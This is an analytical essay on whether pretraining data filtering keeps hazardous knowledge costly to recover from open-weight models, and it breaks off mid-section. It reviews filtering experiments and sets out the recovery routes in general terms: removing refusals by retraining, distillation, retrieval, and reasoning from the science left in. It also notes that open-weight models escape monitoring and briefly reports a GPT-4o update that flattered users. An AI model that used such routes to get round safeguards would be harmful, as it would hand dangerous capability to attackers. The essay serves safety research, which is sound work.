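# Falling inference prices and how long data filtering keeps hazardous knowledge expensive to derive

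## What data filtering removes and what it costs to derive it again

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents or passages on a chosen subject before a developer first trains a language model. Developers use it to produce a model that lacks, for example, knowledge of the more dangerous parts of biology but is otherwise as capable. The model may not stay ignorant, because hazardous knowledge builds on ordinary science, and a model that reasons well might derive some of it from the science that the filter left in. The computation this takes costs money, but the price has been falling. How much protection a filter provides therefore depends on how much the derivation costs today and how fast that cost falls.

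### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights, or parameters, set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the text wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns facts from this text, so it can name the capital of Mongolia only if enough documents mentioned it for the weights to encode it.

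Later stages of training, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. They add comparatively little knowledge, and a model that has learned to refuse a question can still contain the answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and others in which researchers found such knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

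*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter that removes text related to biological threats before a model is trained. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and a document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set. A small text classifier, trained on labelled examples, then scores the remaining documents and rejects those above a threshold. The pipeline used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. For most of the pretraining text, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless. The models trained on the rest scored close to chance on some tests of the removed subject. In an accompanying blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the work,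 argued that even a model that never refuses is of little use to an attacker if it does not know the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise scientific and engineering facts because only a small share of documents state them, and that it works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness because a model can pick those up almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits the mixed results that other teams have had. It also suggests a weakness, since a fact that few documents state may still follow from facts stated in thousands of documents that the filter leaves in.

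### Why developers of open-weight models care most

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Besides filtering training data, a company that keeps its weights private can screen what users ask and what the model answers, close accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way, because copies were already on other people's machines. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off any screening software that came with them and undo the model's refusals with further training.

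So the developer has to act before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that filtering is uniquely durable because no user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so it is partly a developer's own case for how to release such models responsibly. The argument is sound for reactivation, but it does not settle whether a user could build the capability from scratch, and Tse and colleagues recommend filtering only as one of several safeguards.

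### Four ways to the missing knowledge

A user of a filtered model might recover what the filter removed by asking the model to recall it, looking it up, retraining the model, or having the model derive it. These methods require very different resources.

Recall is the cheapest route. Where it works, the user pays only for a short question and a short answer, so cost is no barrier. No filter catches everything, and the model may have learned from what slipped through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of reliably labelling hazardous documents at the scale of a training set. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so a developer who filters whole documents must either lose a good document or keep a bad paragraph. Casper and colleagues add that larger models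 might need more thorough filtering if they learn more from each example, though nobody has established this.

A filtered model can still look up hazardous knowledge if it is given a document that contains the answer, or a search tool that can find one. Filtering does little to prevent this. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models given the relevant passage did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The hard part is finding the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find it, a person could use the same tool without a model, so the model adds little. That seems right when a single page answers the question, but less obviously right when the knowledge is scattered over many papers. Human experts search their own field better than laypeople do, and a model without that knowledge may search badly for the same reason, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this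 in large models.

Retraining means continuing to train the downloaded model on text about the removed subject. The computation is cheap, but suitable text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. Their own team has described the resulting protection in different ways. In the University of Oxford's press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Stephen Casper says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. EleutherAI is more guarded. It does not expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes it is enough against people who have little. EleutherAI's claim is more reliable, since a model can in principle learn later whatever it could have learned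 at the start. Distillation, which is training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one, is also a form of retraining, and it can restore missing knowledge if the larger model has it.

Derivation means working out the removed knowledge by reasoning from what the model still knows, without a hidden document or a training set. Derivation friction here means the extra money, time and skill this takes compared with using a model that can recall the answer.

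It is unclear whether a model can derive the kind of knowledge that developers filter out. Casper and colleagues list among their field's unsolved problems whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. They cite experiments in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, ranks the curation of training data among the best available methods for making open-weight models resist tampering, but says in the same passage that researchers do not understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge.

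However, a model can draw some of these inferences during training. The results are then in the weights, and the user pays only for the model to recall them. The model has to work out everything else while someone is using it. Of the four routes, derivation is the only one that a user pays for mainly in inference compute, so it is the only one whose cost should fall more or less directly as running a model gets cheaper.

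### The cost of one success

Inference means running a model after it has been trained, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs it. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. A plain answer may take a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which can be many times longer than the answer.

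The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the clearest gains from step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can verify each step. It also notes that chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive. Much hazardous knowledge is empirical. A model may reason its way to a plausible answer, but confirming it takes an experiment or a person who already knows.

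Most attempts at a hard problem fail, and the user pays for the failures too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer accordingly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first success comes on attempt number k is (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p, and the average number of attempts works out at 1/p. Multiplying by the cost of one attempt, and adding the cost of finding out which attempt succeeded, gives:

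expected cost of one success = (price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ probability of success) + cost of checking

In an invented case, tokens cost 10 dollars per million, an attempt uses 50 million tokens, and 1% of attempts succeed. Each attempt costs 500 dollars and a success takes 100 attempts on average, so the expected cost is 50,000 dollars, excluding any checking. The number of attempts needed varies widely. A user who gives up after 100 attempts has a 37% chance of no success, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 300 attempts, or 150,000 dollars.

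The following sections call the token part of this sum the cost per completed task. It is the price of all tokens spent to get one correct result, including failed attempts. Evaluators already use such measures for commercial work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, reports a cost per successful attempt of about 13 cents for GPT-5.6-sol and about 48 cents for Claude Opus 5. Current models often complete those tasks, so dividing by the success rate adds little to the cost, whereas in the invented case it multiplies the cost by 100.

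The token bill can shrink when the price per token falls at constant quality (that is, for models at a given level of capability), when reasoning efficiency improves so that a model needs fewer tokens to reach a given result, or when the success rate rises. These effects multiply, so modest changes can together reduce the bill a lot. If the price halves, the number of tokens halves and the success rate doubles, a bill of 50,000 dollars falls to 6,250. The lower price alone would have reduced it only to 25,000.

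Cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of having people check a model's outputs. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, adds the cost of human review to every attempt. It assumes that a reviewer earns 50 dollars an hour and looks at each picture for 20 seconds, which comes to about 28 cents a picture. A scientific claim takes longer to assess. If an expert had to spend one hour at the same wage on each of the 100 attempts in the invented case, checking would add another 5,000 dollars. A better success rate would reduce that sum, because there would be fewer failures to read.

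If the success rate is zero, the cost is infinite at any token price, as Erol and colleagues note of their own measure. This might happen if the filter removed something that can't be derived from the remaining science, such as the result of a measurement. But evaluators would have trouble telling an impossible task from an expensive one. An evaluator who sees 100 failures in a row can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. A true rate of 1%, which implies a cost of 50,000 dollars per success, would still be possible, and ruling it out would take about 300 failures in a row. At 500 dollars per attempt, few evaluators will have run that many.

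The assumption that attempts are independent may also be wrong. *The Retry Tax* (2026) separates the average cost of completed tasks from the cost of completing the next one. The two differ because easy tasks are finished early and further retries go to the hard ones. Something similar may happen with a filtered model. If every line of reasoning about a question runs into the same missing fact, the hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first, and a success rate averaged over many questions will make that question look cheaper to answer than it is.

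Barrier height is the cost of one successful derivation today divided by the user's budget. If a derivation costs 50,000 dollars, the barrier height is 10 for a person with 5,000 dollars to spend and 1 for a group with 50,000. The annual factor is the number by which that cost is divided each year, so a factor of 10 reduces it to one tenth after a year. For the knowledge that developers actually filter out, does derivation stay unaffordable for years, for months, or not at all?

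## Experiments on filtered models: how large the gap is

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train pairs of models from scratch with the same design, size and amount of training text, differing only in whether that text covers the chosen subject. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, nearly all of them on harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. They report the gap between the two models in test scores, in training compute, or in the amount of text needed to retrain the filtered model. None of them measured derivation friction, which is the dollars of inference needed per correct answer, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

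### Deep Ignorance: the gap in test scores

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To reach that total, they trained the filtered models twice on a small part of the text. They measured knowledge of the removed subject with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for hazardous biology. Random guessing gets 25% of them right, but the team found that always choosing the longest option gets 46%, so a model could score well above chance without any knowledge of biology.

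They therefore built two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The completion version has 1,076 questions and does not present the options together. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
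|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple-choice version | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, completion version | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, MMLU included | 56.1% | 55.5% |

On the completion version, the filter removed the unfiltered model's entire margin above chance. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered one 10, so the filter removed only about 42% of the margin. Three milder combinations of filters gave almost the same results, with averages over the two versions between 30.4% and 31.0%, compared with 29.9% for the strictest.

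The remaining 10 points may not reflect any knowledge of the subject. In a separate experiment, the team had another language model rewrite documents about the removed subject to make them false, then trained filtered models on them. Scores on the proxy questions often went up, even though false documents should not teach true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the tests. Such a model can't tell a user the answer, but it might still do better than chance at picking the right one out of several candidates, which would make checking a little cheaper.

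The team also had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model on them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them. Derivation needs that ability, but it also requires the model to work out the missing fact from more general ones. The questions, which the team designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, did not require this.

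Anthropic made a similar comparison for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models they call medium-sized. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance, somewhat less than in the multiple-choice version of *Deep Ignorance*. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove, and the result is weak evidence about how filtering affects models with more.

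Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. They tried six ways of spotting hazardous documents, and a large model given written instructions did best on artificial examples written by language models. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. To find out how much hazardous knowledge a filter removes, a developer apparently has to train a model on the filtered text and test it.

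### Token-level filtering: the gap in training compute

Once a model scores at chance, a test can't measure any further loss of capability. Measuring the loss in training compute avoids this limit. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep knowledge of biology.

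They had a small classifier label every token, rather than dropping whole documents. They then either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them. Only about 23% of the documents in their training text contained no medical tokens, and only half the tokens in the documents rejected by a document-level classifier were medical. Token filtering could reduce medical knowledge by the same amount with less damage to biology. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with it scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as the unfiltered model on everything else.

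Rathi and Radford then worked out how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered model. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. The gap grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 7,000-fold gap in compute corresponds to an 84-fold gap in size. On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good as an unfiltered one with 21 million, or one with 330 million if document filtering is used.

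A filtered model would need more than 7,000 times its compute to match its unfiltered twin, because prediction error on medical text falls more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. Suppose the error falls as compute to the power −a without a filter and as compute to the power −b with one, where b is smaller than a. If the gap on Rathi and Radford's measure is R, the filtered model needs R^(a/b) times its compute to match its twin. If, for illustration, a were twice b, a gap of 7,000 would mean that the filtered model needs 49 million times its compute. Training ever larger models on the same filtered text would therefore not close the gap in any practical sense.

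Token filtering may leave hazardous knowledge easier to derive than document filtering does. Because it is more precise, it preserves more of the surrounding science, as the developer wants, but a model trying to derive the missing part would reason from that same science. Document filtering is cruder and may remove some of those premises as well. Rathi and Radford did not test whether their method leaves derivation easier.

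### What happens to the documents a filter misses

A missed document can let a model recall something it would otherwise need a lot of compute to derive, so a filter's errors matter as much as its average effect. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added further errors at random, the compute gap shrank steeply at first and then levelled off. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start.

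In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and colleagues tried knowledge localization, a method that tolerates labelling mistakes. They leave the hazardous text in the training set and confine what the model learns from it to a small, reserved part of the network. For text labelled as hazardous, the training algorithm adjusts only the reserved weights. For text labelled as safe, it switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. For text without a confident label, it adjusts all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

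Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights, compared with all of it under ordinary filtering. This seems to happen because the reserved weights already handle Spanish early in training, so unlabelled Spanish text then mostly adjusts those same weights. Leakage fell as the team increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

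Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, this model contained less knowledge of biology than either of two filtered models. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model needed about 5% to 6% more training compute to reach the same general ability. These are very small models, and the researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

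It is unclear whether missed documents become a bigger problem as models grow. Rathi and Radford's imperfect filters worked better on larger models, but their largest model is too small to settle the question. They say the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training text. In those experiments, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger training sets need ever more accurate filters.

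### Why a widening gap is not a rising barrier

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published later in 2026, supports the finding that the gap grows with scale. It compares plain filtering at several model sizes with GRAM, a method that puts each sensitive subject into a separate module of the network. The filter left virology in and removed other sensitive material. Larger filtered models held their performance on general text and virology but fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects. The paper's explanation is that as an unfiltered model grows, more of its progress on a removed subject comes from texts about that subject, which the filtered model never reads.

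Anthropic, which developed GRAM, notes that it has not tried the method at the scale of its leading models and that it measured how well models predict text, not how well they carry out tasks. It adds that some hazardous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly. Such entangled knowledge would also be the easiest to derive. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from medical text. Its largest model has about 1 billion parameters, and it cautions that its results do not establish that the trends hold for larger models or for hazardous subjects.

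*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a widening gap means a higher barrier. Marosi and Antal withheld harmless skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters, including a programming language, the capitals of countries, and the correct reply to a check in chess. In the main chess experiment, the models received complete games as input, but the training algorithm skipped every move made by a player whose king was in check.

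A chess model with 64 million parameters, trained this way, put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But when two or more replies were legal, it ranked the move actually played above the other legal replies 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned from the rest of chess how to judge replies to check, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to make one. Its training games still included replies to check as context, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without any checks. Those models ranked the legal replies about as well.

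The model could not infer every withheld skill like this. In a text notation for molecules, the team withheld training on the digit that marks where a ring closes, and the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. That digit is a convention that is hard to infer from the rest of the text, whereas good chess moves follow from principles that apply on every turn. The knowledge that developers filter out presumably includes both kinds. In both cases, though, any inference took place during training, not while someone was using the model.

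Marosi and Antal then tracked the gap during training by comparing the odds that each chess model gave to a legal reply over an illegal one. The model without the skill had about 13% of the fully trained model's odds early in training and about 1.4% late in training. The gap therefore widened roughly tenfold, broadly as the other experiments suggested it would. Over the same period, the amount of text needed to teach the missing skill to a fixed level fell. Each time the fully trained model's odds rose by a factor of about 2.7 beyond that level, the amount of text needed fell about tenfold in chess and in web text, and about fourfold in the notation for molecules.

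Both trends can hold because the gap is measured against an otherwise identical unfiltered model, which also keeps improving, while a user only needs the filtered model to derive one particular piece of knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results fit this account, since prediction error on medical text fell with scale in their filtered models too, only more slowly. If the same holds for derivation, a filtered model could become steadily better at working out the missing knowledge while the published gap keeps growing.

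The retraining results below are from the studies that removed a subject from ordinary text. The figure for Rathi and Radford's work is quoted from Marosi and Antal, who add that the share falls as models get larger.

| Experiment | Largest model | Removed subject | Retraining text, as a share of the original training text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology (proxy) | 305 million tokens, 0.06% | Filter still resistant |
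| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Less than 0.2% | Level with unfiltered model |
| Shilov and colleagues, ordinary filters | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens, 2.3% to 2.5% | Level with unfiltered model |

The resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is more than ten times that of the safeguards the team added after training for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues still call it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and the other rows give no reason to think it would have lasted much longer.

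### Training compute and inference compute

A gap in training compute cannot be converted into a gap in inference compute, or the reverse. The developer pays for training once, while the user pays for inference with every question. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 is based on how well a model predicts the next token of medical prose, so it reflects every drug name and abbreviation, most of which have no bearing on any one question a user might ask.

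Suppose a filter had removed two facts from a training set: the product of 317 and 489, and the date of a minor battle. A model that has to answer at once will get both wrong, and both errors will add to the measured gap. If the model can reason in a few steps, it can work out the product for a tiny fraction of a cent, but no amount of reasoning will give it the date. A recall test counts both errors the same way, so the measured gap doesn't show whether deriving the missing knowledge costs almost nothing or is impossible.

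The researchers designed these experiments to test whether a model holds the knowledge and how hard it is to put back. O'Brien and colleagues tested single answers from models they had not trained to follow instructions. Shilov and colleagues relied on prediction error. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models free-form questions, and the answers from those with token filtering were often incoherent as well as wrong. None of these teams let a model reason at length and counted the tokens it used.

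Testing whether these models could derive the filtered knowledge would not have helped much, because the models are too weak. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. If a model that weak fails to derive something, that is hardly evidence about a system that can sustain a long scientific argument.

Even the experiment that puts a price on recovering filtered knowledge measures the cost of retraining a model, not of deriving the knowledge through inference. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences, with viral proteins filtered out. It reports the computation needed to bring a filtered model level with its unfiltered counterpart and converts it into dollars of time on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Someone pays for retraining once per model,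 while the cost of derivation recurs with each new question.

The previous section's formula for the price of a derivation requires the number of tokens per attempt and the probability of success, and the experiments on filtered models provide neither. To get them, a team would have to train a filtered and an unfiltered model, both large enough to reason well, give them the same questions at increasing reasoning budgets, and record how often each succeeds. The difference in cost per success would be the token part of the derivation friction. The questions would also need to be open-ended rather than multiple-choice, because a 25% success rate from guessing would hide the small probabilities that matter here. The main obstacle is probably the expense of training a large model twice.

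According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A broad filter also removes more of the intermediate steps a model could reason from, so derivation should take longer, or fail more often, than after a narrow one. But a broad filter also removes more useful science, and none of these experiments shows how much harder it would make derivation.

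Without measurements, the only guide is what people who work on filtering expect. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, has written that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models become more capable, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. Rathi and Radford expect that advanced filtered models will have to reason at length about the removed subject. They see this as an advantage, because a long chain of thought gives monitoring software more to detect. That helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but with an open-weight model there may be nobody monitoring.

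The initial cost of deriving the filtered knowledge has therefore not been measured. Anyone estimating how long filtering keeps that knowledge expensive to derive has to assume a starting cost, then test how much the estimate depends on it.

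## Experiments on reasoning: whether more thinking fills the gap

Nobody has let a filtered model reason at length about the knowledge it lacks, but researchers have run comparable experiments on other models and harmless subjects. They have trained models on text that contains only scattered hints of a fact, varied how long models reason about facts they can't look up, trained models only on text from before a chosen year, and paid for attempts at unsolved problems. In each case, the model needs something that its training text did not state. More reasoning helps a great deal in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others, depending mainly on the kind of fact that is missing.

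### Facts that follow from principles and facts that do not

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who have studied why language models generate false statements, distinguish systematic facts, such as the product of two numbers, from arbitrary ones, such as the date of a battle.

If a filter removes an arbitrary fact, reasoning can't restore it, however cheap tokens become. If the missing fact is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the model has no reason to prefer any of them, it can name the right one within 1,000 guesses, but the user has to test the guesses to find out which is right. The information then comes from the test. Many measured quantities are like this, because theory narrows the range but someone has to measure the exact value.

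*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) places scientific discoveries between the two kinds, because known facts make some untested claims plausible without settling whether they are true. Suppose that, given everything in the training text, each of these claims has a probability between α and β of being true. Among those a model proposes, we should expect between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true claims for every false one. If every claim has a probability of one tenth, for example, we should expect nine false claims for every true one. Better reasoning can steer a model towards the likelier claims, but it can't raise the expected ratio above β/(1 − β), because the training text lacks the evidence that would settle which claims are true. The researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

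Some of the knowledge a filter removes is systematic, and the cost of deriving it is finite and falls with the price of tokens. Where reasoning produces plausible answers but doesn't settle which are right, cheaper tokens produce more candidates, which somebody still has to sort.

### Longer reasoning about facts and about logic

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without documents or search tools, and varied how much the models reasoned. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce invented answers. GPT-5 mini gave more invented answers when it reasoned longer. Some models settled on an answer early and then made up details to support it, so they ended up wrong and overconfident.

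*TIME* (2025), a benchmark of questions about when things happened, includes both logical and factual tasks. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 consistently did better than comparable models without step-by-step reasoning on questions that required logic. On questions that required finding a date or locating an event, they did better on only some datasets. A model that had picked out the wrong passage sometimes repeated the same reasoning instead of correcting the mistake. These models were searching through text they had been given, so the results are weaker evidence about whether reasoning can make up for knowledge that a filter has removed.

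Both studies date from 2025 and used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their scores may no longer hold. But the theoretical argument in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* does not depend on which model is tested. The argument is that longer reasoning only processes what a fixed model already contains, so it can't add information about the true answer.

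That is correct, but it is also true of mathematics, where longer reasoning plainly helps. A proof adds no information to the axioms, yet finding one can take many hours of computation. Reasoning makes explicit what the model's knowledge already implies. So a model can't recover a date that nothing else in the training text implies, but it may be able to derive a consequence of principles that the filter left in. Whether that is affordable depends on how long the chain of reasoning has to be.

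### Inference from scattered hints during training

A model can also combine hints during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) named this "inductive out-of-context reasoning" in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave existing models further training on examples that never stated a particular fact but jointly implied it. For instance, the examples might give only the distances from an unnamed city to well-known ones, which together imply which city it is. In five tasks of this general kind, the retrained models could state the hidden fact directly and use it to answer other questions, without writing out a chain of thought.

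In some cases this worked even when a model given the training examples in its prompt failed to make the inference. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

Later studies found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers models that read a description early in training and later use it to explain examples. It also cites work in which models learned a behaviour from examples and could then describe it in words.

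For facts that a model infers in this way, the price of reasoning tokens is irrelevant, because the user pays only for recall. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford allow for such inference, warning that a model that reads medical words without learning to predict them may still form a useful representation of them, and citing Treutlein and colleagues. Replacing the words with placeholders avoids this but leaves holes in the text. Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from French phrases quoted in them.

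It is hard to say how often this would defeat a real filter. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on data built around the hidden facts, but the hints about any one fact may be few and far apart in ordinary pretraining text. They called for more realistic tasks and a closer study of model size. A developer can at least test for this with little effort by asking the finished model short questions about the removed subject.

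### Models that stop at a certain year

Training a model only on old text in effect filters out all later knowledge, so researchers can check whether the model derives discoveries that are now known. *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model with a cut-off around 1930. The model's developers, who include Alec Radford, suggest asking such models for later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, the computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936, and the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. So far these tests are only proposals, and the developers expect to need larger models to see how such abilities grow.

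Leakage makes such tests difficult. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (2026), talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937, so some later text must have got into its training set. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked for leakage by measuring the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events together with their years. For models with a historical cut-off, the probability fell around the cut-off date and stayed lower for later events, as it should if later text was excluded. The paper also tested the models with a question about each event, since a correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak. A correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a leaked modern account.

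If a historical model did produce a later discovery, its developers would therefore have to show that its training data had not described that discovery. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how easily recall can be mistaken for reasoning. Researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model five pairs of rival scientific explanations, three from history and two they had constructed. In each pair, only one explanation reinterpreted the phenomenon, and the model had to identify it. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the explanations carried their usual names. When the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label, its accuracy fell to 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

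They conclude that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers, which is plausible but not certain with only five cases. The model still scored 12 out of 12 on the disguised version of Einstein's reinterpretation of an older theory, so it may have recognised the case anyway. Its score on the two constructed cases fell from 83% to 25%, which is odd if it was only recalling what it had learned from history books.

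Zahavy (2026) doubts that reasoning could produce such discoveries at all. In *LLMs can't jump*, he argues that models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. His main case is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to work from. The paper does not test this claim with measurements, and its example is much harder than what a user of a filtered model usually needs to do. Such a user seldom needs a new theory, because the relevant theory is still in the textbooks and the missing piece may be one application of it.

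Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a more modest test that did produce numerical results. They retrained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on entries from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database of materials. They gave each model a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure, and asked for the exact formula. The test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cut-offs.

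The team also varied the training data, from sets where every combination of elements appeared several times to sets where each appeared only once. The models found more of the new materials as the share of combinations that appeared only once went up. This was still true when the researchers held the number of different combinations constant, so variety alone does not explain the increase.

They then ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model got more formulas right with more reasoning, but the composition of the training data still mattered at every setting. Taking 16 answers per question instead of one also raised the success rate substantially. A model retrained only on data from a different science did much worse. In this experiment, extra inference compute helped but did not fully make up for what the training data lacked.

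The test has limits as a model of filtering. The researchers changed the examples the models saw late in training, but did not remove materials science from pretraining. They counted only exact matches, so they may have rejected other materials that met the requirements. They also used worked examples from Claude Opus 5 to teach the models to reason. That newer, stronger model could have passed on later knowledge, though the effect of the training data was already visible before that stage.

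### Open problems on a fixed budget

Reasoning is most likely to make up for missing knowledge in mathematics, since theorems follow from axioms and a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports what it costs to derive results that no training text contained. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wrote it with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of these problems that were open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

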